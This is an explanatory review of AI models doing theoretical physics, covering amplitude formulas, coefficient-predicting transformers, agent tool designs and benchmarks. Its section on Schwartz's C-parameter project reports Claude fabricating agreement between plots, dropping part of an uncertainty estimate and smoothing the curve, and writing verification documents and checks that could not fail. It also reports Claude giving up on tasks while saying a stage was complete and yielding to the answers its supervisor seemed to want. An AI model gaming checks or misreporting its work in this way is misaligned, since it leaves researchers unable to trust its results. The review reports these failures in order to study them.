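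That term is also a product over cuts. Each factor is a sign s if it agrees with another sign t, and 0 if it doesn't. This is the same as ½(s + t), and writing out all the factors gives the guessed formula.

The physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing the paper. They confirmed that the formula satisfies the recursion, then tested it against general properties of gluon amplitudes. One test replaces a gluon with a photon-like particle that doesn't interact with gluons, so the amplitudes for all its possible positions in the order must add up to zero. In the numerical example above, putting gluon 1 in its three possible positions gives 1, −1 and 0, as required.

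The soft limit for gluon n is a weak test of the formula. The last factor is the known soft factor for that gluon, and the remaining factors are the formula for n − 1 gluons, so any guess with this structure would pass. The limit is a better test for the other positive gluons because it takes more work to verify.

Other physicists have since recomputed some cases. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026) works in a different gauge and matches the published results in several examples. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS$_4$* (2026) starts from a curved spacetime and obtains exactly the four-gluon amplitude, although it uses the same convention as Guevara and colleagues at points where the expressions become infinite. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derives the textbook zero in another way and treats the half-collinear results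 as an exception to it. These papers make it fairly safe to say that the amplitudes are nonzero, but the formula for arbitrary n still rests mainly on the proof.

### The same idea for gravitons

Three weeks later, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) describes how the physicists gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it for the gravitational version. The model worked out the amplitudes and wrote a first draft of the new paper.

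Graviton amplitudes have no cyclic order, and they depend on the sizes of the brackets as well as their signs. For four gravitons, the general expression is

½ ( |[12][34]| + |[13][24]| + |[14][23]| )

The simpler formula holds when graviton 4 decays into the other three and z₁ < z₂ < z₄ < z₃. It reads

([21] + [31]) × [32]

Suppose the outgoing gravitons have ω = 1 and z = 0, 1 and 5. Graviton 4 then has ω = −3 and z = 2. The first expression gives ½(9 + 15 + 24) = 24, and the second gives (1 + 5) × 4 = 24. With five gravitons, 44 terms simplify to ([21] + [31] + [41]) × ([32] + [42]) × [43].

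The product comes from a sum over trees, which here are networks without loops that connect the outgoing gravitons. In the decay region, the recursion leaves only the trees in which every graviton except the last attaches to one with a higher number. How each graviton attaches is independent of the others, so the sum over all these trees is the product of the sums for each graviton. OpenAI praises the model for evaluating the sum with a "beautiful and surprising" technique, the directed matrix-tree theorem, but the theorem isn't really needed in this region.

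Guevara and colleagues also derived the formula from an infinite-dimensional symmetry of gravity. This derivation assumes that an identity known to hold for amplitudes with two negative gravitons also holds for those with one, and that the amplitude has no jumps inside the region. The recursion needs neither assumption, so the agreement between the two derivations is better evidence for the assumptions than for the formula.

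OpenAI says much of the time between the two papers went into confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing up, rather than finding the initial conjectures.

### Was the hard part the configuration or the formula?

Lupsasca told the Harvard Gazette that this was the first significant discovery in theoretical physics "done by an AI". Strominger said that without the AI, the group might have found a clever trick the next day, or never. He also said that it felt at one point like working with a creative person, but added that this was "all psychological".

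*LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, treats people's decision to look at the half-collinear regime as the main achievement. It traces the idea to earlier papers by Witten and by Roiban, Spradlin and Volovich. Witten had noted that these amplitudes are concentrated at a single point in twistor space, an alternative description of spacetime, and that point corresponds to the half-collinear condition. Anthropic describes the model's part as pattern recognition but grants that the model found something the physicists had not.

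In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, Krys agrees that the original insight was human but is far more impressed by what followed. Krys wrote a PhD thesis on scattering amplitudes and had used the textbook result of zero for years without questioning it. Krys puts the chance of finding the proof alone at under 5%.

Krys also tested whether a model could have found the loophole, using Claude Opus 4.6 with web search turned off. When Krys asked whether the counting argument had exceptions, the model gave only standard caveats. When told that somebody had found a flaw, it searched widely but didn't find it. It found the flaw only when Krys added that it concerned a special configuration of momenta and asked which kind of spacetime that configuration needed, but with this hint it succeeded every time. This was a small test of a different model, but it suggests that doubting the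 argument was the difficult step, since a good hint made the rest fairly easy.

Two outside physicists commented on the paper in OpenAI's announcement. Nathaniel Craig called it "journal-level research". Nima Arkani-Hamed, whom Guevara and colleagues thank for discussions, said he first encountered these processes about fifteen years earlier and had long suspected that computers could take over the fiddly work of finding simple formulas.

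Physicists had known roughly where to look for about twenty years, so finding the configuration in 2026 was not entirely new. Both the group and an earlier model had failed to find the formula, but it is quite easy to prove once one restricts the problem to the decay region. Choosing that region may have been the decisive step, and it isn't clear who chose it. Krys credits GPT-5.2 Pro with helping to identify it, but the paper has no account of who chose it, and OpenAI did not release a transcript of the gluon work.

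For the graviton calculation, OpenAI (2026) published a 110-page transcript of the physicists' exchange with GPT-5.2 Pro. Krys found the prompts surprisingly minimal, and many do amount to "go ahead", but at least two gave the model more substantial guidance. One told it to use the matrix-tree theorem, and another asked for a region with further simplifications and suggested trying a particular ordering of the z values. The final formula depends on such an ordering, though the model still had to find the right one and carry out the calculation.

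### Guessing millions of coefficients

A model can also guess well without producing a formula that anyone could prove. In *Transforming the Bootstrap*, Cai, Merz and colleagues (2024) studied the form factor whose symbol is a long list of words with whole-number coefficients. They trained transformers to predict the coefficient of a given word. The largest had 245 million parameters, far fewer than large language models have.

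At six loops the symbol has about 4.9 million nonzero coefficients. Cai and colleagues trained a network on 98% of them and tested it on the remaining 100,000, and it predicted 99.3% of those correctly. The network learned the sizes of the coefficients before their signs. Its accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time because its signs were no better than chance, and then rose again.

At 99.3% accuracy, about 700 coefficients in the test set are wrong, and the same error rate over the whole symbol would produce about 34,000 errors. A single wrong coefficient can mean that no function corresponds to the symbol, whereas small errors in a numerical prediction might not matter much.

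The exact relations between coefficients can expose such errors. In one example from Cai and colleagues, the coefficients of four related five-loop words must satisfy

72 + (−88) − (−72) − 56 = 0

If a network gets the sign of −88 wrong, the sum becomes 176, which shows that at least one of the four coefficients is wrong but not which one. Wrong coefficients can also satisfy the relations. Some relations only require two coefficients to be equal, and the networks often satisfied these before learning the correct values. Doubling every coefficient, or setting them all to zero, would satisfy every relation of this type. Cai and colleagues therefore planned to check candidates first with the relations and then against a separate prediction for nearly parallel particles, which is enough to identify the right answer.

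A more serious problem was that the networks failed at loop orders they had not been trained on. When trained on five loops and tested on six, or the other way round, they got at most 3% of the coefficients right, and some of their answers were not numbers at all. Adding a small part of the six-loop symbol to the five-loop training data raised the six-loop accuracy to 94.6%, but an equally large training set taken only from six loops reached 97.7%.

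In another experiment, Cai and colleagues deleted two letters from a 12-letter word in all 66 possible ways and gave the network only the five-loop coefficients of the shorter words. It predicted the six-loop coefficient of the original word with 98.1% accuracy. They suspect that an exact formula relates these coefficients but could not extract it. GPT-5.2 Pro's guess was more useful because it was a one-line formula that people could try to prove.

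In *Learning Scattering Amplitudes with Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, Velie, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied the exact relations as the model made its guesses. Their transformer proposes a value for one coefficient, and ordinary software works out every other coefficient that follows from it. If this leads to a contradiction, the program abandons that line of guesses and tries another. They also added relations that rule out setting every coefficient to zero.

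In a test on the five-loop symbol, compressed to 12,543 words, the method started with as little as 5% of the coefficients and filled in all the others. The result matched the known answer, up to a cyclic relabelling of the letters. The earlier networks had needed almost the whole six-loop symbol as training data.

The relations determined roughly 70% of the coefficients before the search began, and early in the search they fixed about three more after each guess by the transformer. Ordinary linear algebra can also solve the five-loop problem, so the method's usefulness depends on whether it works at higher orders. At those orders, nobody can take a random 5% of the coefficients from a finished answer, so the starting coefficients would have to come from general rules that hold at every loop order. Velie and colleagues submitted their paper six days before Anthropic announced its nine-loop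 result. They say their method needs far less computing power, but they have not yet tried it at nine loops.

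## What went wrong when a model was supervised through a QCD calculation?

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, the Harvard physicist who also built BootLoops, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a complete QCD calculation. Within days, Claude produced a professional-looking draft in which theory and simulation agreed, but its central formula was wrong. In March 2026, Schwartz described this error and many smaller ones in *Vibe Physics*, an essay on Anthropic's website.

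Opus 4.5 is a 2025 model, and by the following August a newer Claude could work on the nine-loop amplitude for days with little supervision. But unlike a bootstrap, Schwartz's calculation could produce an answer that looked finished even if it contained a serious mistake.

### A step at C = 3/4

When an electron and a positron annihilate into quarks and gluons, the particles come out in narrow sprays called jets. The C-parameter is a single number that describes the shape of the whole event. For massless particles with total energy Q, it is

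C = (3/Q²) × the sum of EᵢEⱼ sin²θᵢⱼ over all pairs of particles

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between particles i and j. Two back-to-back jets give C = 0, and a perfectly even spray in all directions gives C = 1.

Three particles always lie in one plane, because their momenta add up to zero. Their C is highest when they have equal energies and fly out 120° apart. Each pair then contributes (1/3)² × 3/4 = 1/12 to the sum, so C = 3 × 3/12 = 3/4. C can exceed 3/4 only if there are at least four particles.

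At the lowest order, only a quark, an antiquark and a gluon come out, so the predicted distribution of C ends at 3/4, in a step instead of fading to zero. If r measures how far an arrangement of the three particles is from the symmetric one, C falls below 3/4 by (81/16)r², and the number of arrangements within r also grows as r². Equal slices of C therefore contain equal numbers of arrangements all the way up to 3/4.

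At the next order, a fourth particle can push C past 3/4, and just above the edge the prediction becomes infinite. The infinities from low-energy gluons normally cancel against loop corrections, but at this order the loop corrections have only three outgoing particles and stay below 3/4. Relative to the height of the step, the largest term is

x = (αₛ/2π)(2C_F + C_A) ln²δ, with δ = (8/3)(C − 3/4)

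Here αₛ is the strength of the QCD coupling, about 0.118, and C_F = 4/3 and C_A = 3 measure how readily quarks and gluons emit gluons. At δ = 0.01, x is 2.3, so the correction is more than twice as large as the step.

Physicists fix this by resummation, which sums the largest terms at every order. Here these terms form the series x − x²/2 + x³/6 − …, which equals 1 − e⁻ˣ and never exceeds 1. At δ = 0.01 the sum is 0.9, and it rises to 1 at the edge, where it joins the curve from below. Physicists call the smooth result a Sudakov shoulder.

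Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber worked this out in 1997 for the largest logarithms (according to Claude's notes on their paper, in Anthropic's *Task 1.2*). *Sudakov Shoulder Resummation for Thrust and Heavy Jet Mass* (Bhattacharya, Schwartz and Zhang, 2022) reached the next level of accuracy for two other measures of an event's shape. Schwartz wanted the same accuracy for the C-parameter. This required a factorisation formula, on which all the later results depend. The formula splits the cross-section near the shoulder into a hard function for the three original particles, a jet function for the radiation inside each jet, and a soft function for low-energy radiation between the jets.

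### Text prompts only

Schwartz chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student, with established methods and an answer he was confident he could work out himself. He first asked all the leading models to produce the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then supervised Claude, limiting himself to text prompts. He could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in work by GPT or Gemini if they too had received only text prompts.

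Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each proposed a plan, and the merged plan had 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote each task's result to its own file and looked up earlier results there instead of relying on its memory. The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours.

The project took 270 sessions, 51,248 messages, 110 drafts and about 36 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. It also took 50 to 60 hours of Schwartz's time. He estimates that the same paper would have taken one to two years with a student, or three to five months if he had worked alone without AI.

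### The wrong jet function

The central error appears in the draft of 22 December, Schwartz's *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder in e+e− Annihilation* (2025), where Claude took the jet functions from the 2022 paper and only rescaled them. Claude's notes on that paper, Anthropic's *Task 1.1*, list the factorisation structure among the insights relevant to the C-parameter.

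In the 2022 paper, the jet functions depend only on a jet's mass m, which grows as the jet spreads out. For the C-parameter, the direction of the spread matters too, because near the symmetric arrangement only momentum out of the plane can push C above 3/4. A jet that splits in two at an angle φ to the plane adds

(9/2)(m²/Q²) sin²φ

to C, which is zero if the jet splits within the plane. The draft has (8/3)m²/Q² for every angle. It claims to derive this by putting jet masses into the formula for three massless particles and expanding. That formula doesn't apply to jets with mass, and the expansion as written gives 27/4, not 8/3. But 8/3 is the factor in δ, which was in Claude's notes on Catani and Webber, so the known answer may have leaked into the derivation.

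The draft also contradicts itself. It correctly states that a low-energy gluon emitted within the plane doesn't raise C. But if that gluon is close to a jet, it also gives the jet some mass, which raises C according to the jet formula.

Schwartz missed the error at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm the mistake. He then told Claude that its treatment of collinear radiation was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so and corrected everything that depended on that function.

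### Why the simulation agreed anyway

EVENT2 is an old program that computes the distribution to second order by Monte Carlo. Claude compiled it, wrote the analysis scripts and compared the output with its own formula. Claude got simple factors of two and the histogram bins wrong, and needed several tries before the output matched the formula. Schwartz's December draft then reported "excellent agreement" for every part of the calculation, although the jet functions were wrong.

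The comparison tested the coefficients of ln²δ and ln δ at second order. Catani and Webber had published both in 1997, and Claude had them in its notes. The draft obtained the second coefficient, 3C_F + β₀/2, by listing contributions that add up to the known value. (β₀ describes how quickly the coupling changes with energy.) It attributed β₀/2 to the changing coupling and left out the gluon jet, supposedly to avoid counting the same effect twice. The total was right, but this explanation was wrong. In the final paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), β₀/2 comes from the gluon jet.

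Even a comparison done honestly could have missed part of the error. In the final paper, the dependence on φ adds a term of −4(2C_F + C_A) ln 3 to the jet functions, and the soft function contributes the same amount with the opposite sign. The two cancel in the coefficient that EVENT2 tests. The purpose of the paper, however, was the resummed prediction, where they don't cancel in the same way because the jet and soft functions are evaluated at different energies.

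### Fabricated agreement

Schwartz found that Claude had fabricated some of the agreement between plots by adjusting parameters instead of looking for the mistakes that caused the mismatch. When he questioned a ln 3 term, Claude admitted that it had been "just masking the problem".

The worst case was a plot of the final prediction with an uncertainty band. Schwartz had asked for the standard method, which varies the energy scales of the hard, jet and soft functions and records how much the result changes. Claude dropped the hard variations as too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked just as Schwartz had hoped, and the correct plot in the final paper looks similar, so nobody could have detected the problem from the picture. After this, Schwartz decided he would have to check every step himself.

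The draft has a smaller example that takes only arithmetic to check. To show that three particles can reach C = 3/4, it multiplies 6 by 1/3 three times, writes the result as 2/9 × 3, and sets this equal to 3/4. The correct product is 2/9, without the extra factor of 3, and 2/9 × 3 is 2/3, not 3/4. Claude had left out the formula's denominator and still arrived at the expected answer. It had made nearly the same mistake in its notes on Catani and Webber, but noticed and corrected it there.

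Hiding mismatches makes a matching plot much weaker evidence. Suppose that a formula has a 50% chance of being right before it is compared with a simulation, and that correct formulas match the simulation 95% of the time and wrong ones 5% of the time. A match then raises the probability that the formula is right to 95%. If the system hides half of all mismatches by presenting them as matches, correct formulas appear to match 97.5% of the time and wrong ones 52.5%, so a match raises the probability only to 65%. If it hides every mismatch, the probability stays at 50%.

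Schwartz attributed this to Claude's eagerness to please. He noticed that if he pressed it long enough on one point, it would eventually give the answer he seemed to want, whether or not that answer was justified.

### Checks that could not fail

Claude often reported that it had verified something when it hadn't. When asked to confirm that the resummed formula reproduced the known second-order terms, it wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that did not appear in the paper. It admitted this when Schwartz challenged it. In another case, it had simplified the resummation code to a known expression multiplied by a suppression factor. The code correctly returned the known expression when the factor was set to 1, but it would have done so whatever the correct formula was. Schwartz found the problem only after hours of debugging.

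Schwartz's December draft contains similar checks. To show that the reference scale μ cancels, it equates two different combinations of three logarithms and sets both to zero. If μ = Q and c = C − 3/4, the first combination is 3 ln c and the second is −ln c.

The draft also gives 12C_F + 2β₀ as the result of a "direct calculation" of a coefficient in the soft function, and cites its agreement with a consistency condition as confirmation. The calculation it describes can't produce that result, because β₀ depends on the number of quark types and the calculation involves only one low-energy gluon and no additional quarks. The coefficient in the final paper is 2(2C_F + C_A) ln 3.

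Earlier, while working on the soft function, Claude had asserted without a derivation that low-energy radiation raises C in proportion to its energy. When Schwartz made it start again, Claude found that only the component out of the plane affects C. GPT eventually solved the integral, and Claude put the solution into the paper.

Schwartz encountered many other errors:

| Error | What exposed it |
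|---|---|
| Claude finished 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage and announced that it was ready for the second | Schwartz checked the plan |
| Formulas in the paper differed from Claude's own notes | Schwartz made Claude compare them file by file |
| Claude returned to textbook conventions after writing down different ones | Schwartz's supervision |
| The draft kept forgotten sections, repetitions and guesses presented as derivations | Schwartz read it section by section |
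| A leftover log(4π) came from a misapplied standard subtraction | Schwartz; Claude, GPT and Gemini could not sort it out |

Other models helped, and Schwartz took agreement among all three as a good sign. But he found several cases in which all three had missed the same terms, so he still went through the calculations himself. Claude also tended to stop looking for errors after finding one, so he had to keep asking until it found no more.

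### Is the final paper right?

Schwartz considers the final paper sound and valuable to quantum field theory, mainly for its new factorisation formula. He takes full responsibility for it. The paper estimates an uncertainty of 15–20% near the shoulder, which it describes as comparable to that of similar predictions. Data from past colliders are still too sparse in this region for a sharp test.

A few errors remain in the version dated 7 January. The definition of C as a sum over pairs has a factor of 3/2 where it needs 3, which would give the symmetric arrangement C = 3/8. A later equation has the correct factor. The coefficient of ln²δ also loses a factor of two from one line to the next, though its final value matches the one known since 1997. These look like write-up mistakes that don't affect the main results, but they resemble those in the December draft, and a specialist checking for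 such errors missed them.

Chua (2026) reports in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* that Schwartz predicts language models will surpass human intelligence within five years. Because he expects so much of AI, the failures he lists are more credible than his estimate that Claude made his research ten times faster. That estimate also has no control to compare it with.

One objection is that only someone able to do the calculation could have caught the errors. Schwartz largely agrees, and calls expertise in the field essential for judging Claude's work. His rules kept his own calculations out of the prompts, but the prompts still drew on his knowledge. When he told Claude which part of a 70-page draft was wrong, and that it needed a new jet function, he gave away much of the solution.

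The objection is too strong for some of the errors. Any careful reader could see that 2/9 × 3 is not 3/4, and standard tests exposed many of the bugs. Schwartz had to tell Claude which tests to run, but Claude then finished each one in about five minutes, while a student new to the test might have needed two weeks. Finding the wrong jet function, however, required understanding how the C-parameter differs from thrust and heavy jet mass, and Schwartz had co-written the paper that Claude copied from.

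Matt von Hippel raises another problem in 4gravitons' *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren't*, drawing on a blog post by Minas Karamis. Student projects are mainly meant to train the student, who gains expertise by struggling through mistakes. When an AI needs the same supervision, the project produces a paper but doesn't train another physicist who could supervise the next project.

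## How are agents kept from making such errors?

Checking every step of an agent's work, as Schwartz ended up doing, is too slow for anyone who wants to run many calculations. Several groups have tried to reduce the checking people must do by giving the model fewer chances to make mistakes and leaving more of the checking to ordinary programs.

### Small steps, each with a test

Lundstrum's final checks exposed Claude's inconsistent treatment of γ₅. To catch mistakes earlier, Lundstrum also divided each calculation into short pieces of Mathematica code, each with an output that could be tested on its own. The aim was to trust the code without reading most of it.

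The one-loop calculation has only 12 diagrams, which Lundstrum drew by hand and gave to Claude as images. Claude first listed the loop integrals and had FeynCalc, an established program for particle-physics algebra, evaluate them. The code for this was short enough to read. Claude then wrote a routine that converts long products of spin matrices to a standard form. Lundstrum did several of these conversions by hand, and the routine had to reproduce them before Claude could apply it to the rest.

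The next step was to work out the colour factors, which count the ways quarks and gluons can exchange colour, the charge of the strong force. They follow from one identity:

Σₐ Tᵃᵢⱼ Tᵃₖₗ = ½ (δᵢₗδⱼₖ − δᵢⱼδₖₗ/N)

The eight matrices Tᵃ describe how gluons change a quark's colour, N = 3 is the number of colours, and δ is 1 if its two indices are equal and 0 otherwise. Setting j = k and summing over the three colours gives ½(3 − 1/3) = 4/3, the value of C_F in the C-parameter calculation. Some physicists use matrices that are larger by √2, which turns 4/3 into 8/3. Both conventions work if the definition of the coupling matches, but a calculation that takes one step from each is wrong by a factor of two. Lundstrum checked Claude's colour factors by hand.

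Even so, Claude applied Fierz transformations, which reorder the quarks in a product, before Lundstrum asked for them. It also kept writing its own routines for tasks that FeynCalc and similar programs already perform. Lundstrum had told it at the start to use the existing routines and had to repeat the instruction regularly.

At two loops, Lundstrum found no diagram that Claude had translated into the wrong formula. To check the drawings, Claude later repeated the work from the output of QGRAF, a program that lists every diagram, and the results agreed. Lundstrum tested fewer intermediate steps this time and relied more on checks of the final answer. This saves effort, but if a pole fails to cancel, the mistake could be in any of hundreds of diagrams, whereas a failed test of one routine shows where to look.

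The instructions were reusable. For a third calculation, on a hypothetical nuclear process called neutrinoless double beta decay, Lundstrum gave a new agent the code and instructions from the one-loop work and told it to change only the spin structures. The whole calculation took a few hours, and the infinite terms agreed with published values on the first attempt. Reuse was easy in this case because all the diagrams had already appeared in the earlier work. The comparison didn't cover the finite terms, which were the reason for doing the calculation, so confidence in them depends on the tests of the original code.

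### One decay width from diagram to number

It is easiest to see which test catches which mistake in a short calculation, such as that for the decay of a Higgs boson into a bottom quark and its antiquark. This decay has a single tree diagram with one vertex, and the quantity to compute is the partial width, which measures how fast the particle decays in this way. *Agentic Diagrammatica* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation in six steps, for which an agent that writes its own code makes about 15 choices that could each make the result wrong.

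Call the Higgs mass M, the quark mass m and the strength of the vertex y. The amplitude is y multiplied by one factor for the quark and one for the antiquark. Squaring it and summing over spins gives

4y²(p₁·p₂ − m²)

where p₁ and p₂ are the energy-momenta of the two quarks. The minus sign comes from the spin sum for the antiquark, which contains −m where the one for the quark contains +m. Conservation of energy and momentum fixes p₁·p₂ at M²/2 − m², so the expression equals 2y²M²β², where β = √(1 − 4m²/M²) is the speed of the quarks as a fraction of the speed of light. The last step multiplies this by the momentum of either quark, Mβ/2, divides by 8πM², and includes a factor of 3 because the quarks can have any of three colours:

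Γ = 3y²Mβ³/(8π)

The strength of the vertex is y = m/v, where v = 246.2 GeV sets the scale of all masses that come from the Higgs field. With M = 125.2 GeV and m = 2.79 GeV, the width is 1.91 MeV. Menzo and colleagues' agent got the same number.

Some plausible mistakes would change the answer as follows:

| Mistake | Result | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| +m in the antiquark's spin sum | 1.92 MeV | The behaviour at low quark speeds |
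| y = √2m/v, another common definition | 3.83 MeV | A known value |
| No factor for colour | 0.64 MeV | A known value |
| A quark mass of 4.18 GeV | 4.28 MeV | A known value |
| Two normalisations of the quark factors | Not an energy | The units |

The first mistake is the hardest to notice because it changes the calculated width by only 0.2%, too little for a comparison with experiment to reveal. It replaces β³ with β, which gives the correct formula for a different kind of particle, a pseudoscalar. A scalar such as the Higgs boson can decay into two quarks only if they orbit each other with one unit of angular momentum, which makes the decay rare when the quarks are slow. Letting the quark mass approach M/2, where the quarks are slow, would therefore reveal the error.

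The quark mass is a different sort of problem, because an agent can't tell which value to use by checking the algebra. Both values in the table are legitimate, but a quark's mass depends on the energy scale at which physicists define it, and the two values are defined at different scales. Using the value at the Higgs mass includes most of the effect of the missing loops.

### Letting the agent choose only the diagram

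In Menzo and colleagues' system, the agent only fills in a short form with the particles, their spins and masses, the coupling and one of about 20 types of vertex. A program then turns the form into FeynCalc code and does the rest of the calculation, including the algebra. This keeps the signs and normalisations the same every time, and a physicist can read the form quickly.

Menzo and colleagues illustrate the benefit by assuming, without having measured it, that each choice has a 5% chance of being wrong. An agent that makes all 15 choices would then get them all right only 46% of the time. The form leaves three to five choices, and the agent would get all of those right 77% to 86% of the time. Errors would still be fairly common, but they are much easier to find.

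As a test, Claude Opus 4.6 used the system to derive every decay of one particle into two that a single vertex allows, for particles with spin 0, ½ or 1. It produced 19 formulas in one session, with 66 tool calls and 29 minutes of model time. It then compared four of them with reference values for known particles:

| Decay | Computed | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson to bottom quarks | 1.91 MeV | 1.96 MeV |
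| Z boson to an electron and a positron | 83.9 MeV | 83.9 MeV |
| W boson to an electron and a neutrino | 227.2 MeV | 228.9 MeV |
| Top quark to a W boson and a bottom quark | 1.479 GeV | 1.424 GeV |

Differences of a few per cent are normal at tree level. But these comparisons would miss mistakes such as a wrong sign, because the fermions produced are all very light compared with the decaying particle. The Higgs comparison is weak in any case, since experiments have measured the boson's total width only roughly. The agent also derived several formulas in two different conventions for the couplings, and they matched exactly. This catches mistakes in the conversion, but the two versions weren't independent, because the same program generated both.

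A check built into the tools caught one physical error when the agent tried to test its formula on a top quark that decays into a W boson and a bottom *antiquark*. This decay would turn a charge of 2/3 into 4/3, so the program rejected it, and the agent corrected the mistake. The decay width alone would not have revealed the error, since the formulas for the correct and incorrect decays differ only in a term that is zero for the W boson, which interacts with quarks of only one handedness.

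The form can't prevent every wrong entry. One of the sample forms in *Agentic Diagrammatica* gives the bottom quark a mass of 2.79 GeV but a coupling of 0.017, which corresponds to a mass of about 4.2 GeV. In the exact formula, this mismatch would give a result of 4.3 MeV instead of 1.91 MeV. It does little harm in the sample, which is meant for rough estimates, but an agent could submit the same combination for an exact calculation because both entries are valid numbers in the right places.

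Restricting the agent also limits what it can compute. The exact tools handle only tree-level decays into two particles and collisions of two particles that produce two. Menzo and colleagues point out that an agent confined to such tools can't notice an unexpected relation between two results the way GPT-5.2 Pro did with the gluon amplitudes.

### Fixed programs and recorded choices

Many calculations can't be reduced to a form because they require judgement along the way. One example is computing parton distributions, the shares of a particle's momentum that its quarks and gluons carry, from simulations of QCD on a grid of points in space and time. Physicists have to decide which part of the noisy data to fit and how to extend the results beyond the distances the simulation covers.

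*LaMET-Agent* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates these decisions from the arithmetic. A file called the manifest lists the data, methods and settings, and a program checks it against written rules before anything runs. Each rule comes with an explanation of its physical or statistical purpose, which helps the model suggest a correction. Fixed programs then do all the numerical work. When a decision is needed, they send the model a summary of the data and a narrow question, such as the distance at which a fit should begin. They reject any distance below 0.5 femtometres, perform the fit and query the model again if the fit is poor. If several attempts fail, they keep the best fit and put a warning in the report.

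In LaMET-Agent, the manifest lists the variations that make up the uncertainty, and the programs run all of them and combine the results. The model writes a review at the end but can't change any of the numbers. This design makes it hard to repeat the worst thing Claude did when working with Schwartz, when it dropped part of an uncertainty estimate and smoothed the curve.

The record shows what the model chose, but not whether the choice was good. The model may choose differently if asked again, so exactly reproducing a result requires copying the recorded answers into the manifest. He and colleagues tested the system on four analyses of pions and kaons and obtained results consistent with the published ones. A new analysis would have no published result against which to detect a bad choice.

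Schwartz separates the work in a similar way in the BootLoops toolkit. Its programs, not Claude, compute every number and symbol. When a tool is missing, Claude writes one, tests it on cases with known answers and adds it to the toolkit. The toolkit grows this way even though the model doesn't learn from one problem to the next. This has produced about a hundred programs for loop integrals alone.

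A faulty routine in a shared toolkit can also affect every later calculation that uses it. BootLoops therefore includes programs that only check the others. One confirms that a set of integrals matches its diagram before the computationally intensive reduction starts. Another independently recomputes where an integral can become singular, because the singular points determine the alphabet for a bootstrap.

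### Agents that run collider software

Predictions for the LHC usually come from large programs that physicists have tested for years, so an agent can rely on these programs for the physics and concentrate on running them properly. *MadAgents* (Plehn, Schiller and Schmal, 2026) describes a group of agents built around MadGraph, which generates diagrams and simulated collisions. One agent plans the work, another delegates each step to a specialist, and a reviewer examines the plan and the results. The plan guards against skipped work, such as the seven tasks Claude left out in Schwartz's project.

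In one demonstration, the agents installed MadGraph and several related programs, including a large data-analysis package that they had to compile from source. When MadGraph failed to start because a Python module was missing, an agent read the error message, installed the module and tried again. In another demonstration, the agents repeated a simulation from a published paper, working only from the PDF. These were single runs that Plehn and colleagues did not select for success, so they show what the system can do but not how often it succeeds.

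Failures in installing software are easy to notice because most produce an error message, but a simulation with the wrong quark mass runs without one. The reviewer might catch the mistake, but in these demonstrations it was the same model as the agents it was reviewing, GPT-5.1, and could easily make the same assumptions.

OpenAI's *How Researchers Are Using AI to Chase a New Physics* (2026) describes FERMIACC, a similar system that physicists in Santa Barbara use to look for new particles that could explain an unexpected signal in collider data. Agents propose a theory, run MadGraph and other standard programs, and compare the simulated collisions with the measurements. Fixed checks reject theories in which particles interact or decay in forbidden ways. A full pass can take less than ten minutes, while the same work would take a graduate student weeks.

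To show why this matters, OpenAI cites an apparent new particle in 2015 data from the LHC. The signal inspired about 500 papers before it disappeared as more data came in. FERMIACC could have saved much of the effort of writing those papers, but it could not have shown that the signal was a fluke, because many theories fitted the original data well.

### How often do the models get it right?

The best models now make few mistakes on well-posed problems. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, ranging from difficult coursework to easy research. Twelve scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1-Sol solved all 75. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, solved about half.

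In 23% of the failures among the stronger half of the models, the model replaced what the problem specified with something more familiar. Kimi-K3, for example, derived the requested charge correctly, then multiplied it by the coupling to match the usual textbook definition. Claude made a similar mistake in Schwartz's project when it returned to textbook conventions. Another 22% of the failures were slips in the calculation. GPT-5.6-Terra, for instance, got the square of a Higgs mass wrong by a factor of two because it overlooked the normalisation of the field, a kind of mistake that a fixed program prevents.

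Liu and colleagues first used a computer algebra program to check each answer against the reference. If the program could not confirm a match, a language model, Claude Opus 5, graded the answer. The program confirmed only 68% of GPT-6.1-Sol's answers, so GPT-6.1-Sol's perfect score depends on Claude's grading for 24 of the 75 problems.

To test how reliable such judges are, Liu and colleagues had three experts examine 60 responses. Opus 5 agreed with the experts about whether the answer was correct in 98% of cases, and GPT-5.6 in 92%. The models agreed with the experts much less often about whether the reasoning supported the answer, in 73% and 67% of cases respectively.

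Reasoning can fail in this way even when the answer is right. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find how a quantity depends on a parameter. Its calculation implied that the quantity was always 2, but after what it called "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)", it stated the correct formula, which does depend on the parameter. The judge found this kind of mismatch in 7.2% of correct answers on average, but it disagreed with the experts on about a quarter of the responses, so the true rate could be quite different.

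This is discouraging for systems that use one model to review another. The judging models were given a reference solution, which makes a correct answer fairly easy to recognise, but they still judged the reasoning poorly. A model reviewing new research has to judge the reasoning without a reference.

The reference answers can be wrong too, as some were for 50 unpublished problems that Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, collected so that no model could have memorised the answers. Kagan-Kans reports that the leading models solved about 60% in preliminary results that Raju presented in September 2026. By the time the full set was ready, GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve nearly 90%. Raju and his colleagues then showed it the human solutions to the problems it had apparently failed and asked where it had gone wrong. Its response attributed the mistakes to the human solutions, which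 was correct in all but one case and raised its score to 49 out of 50.

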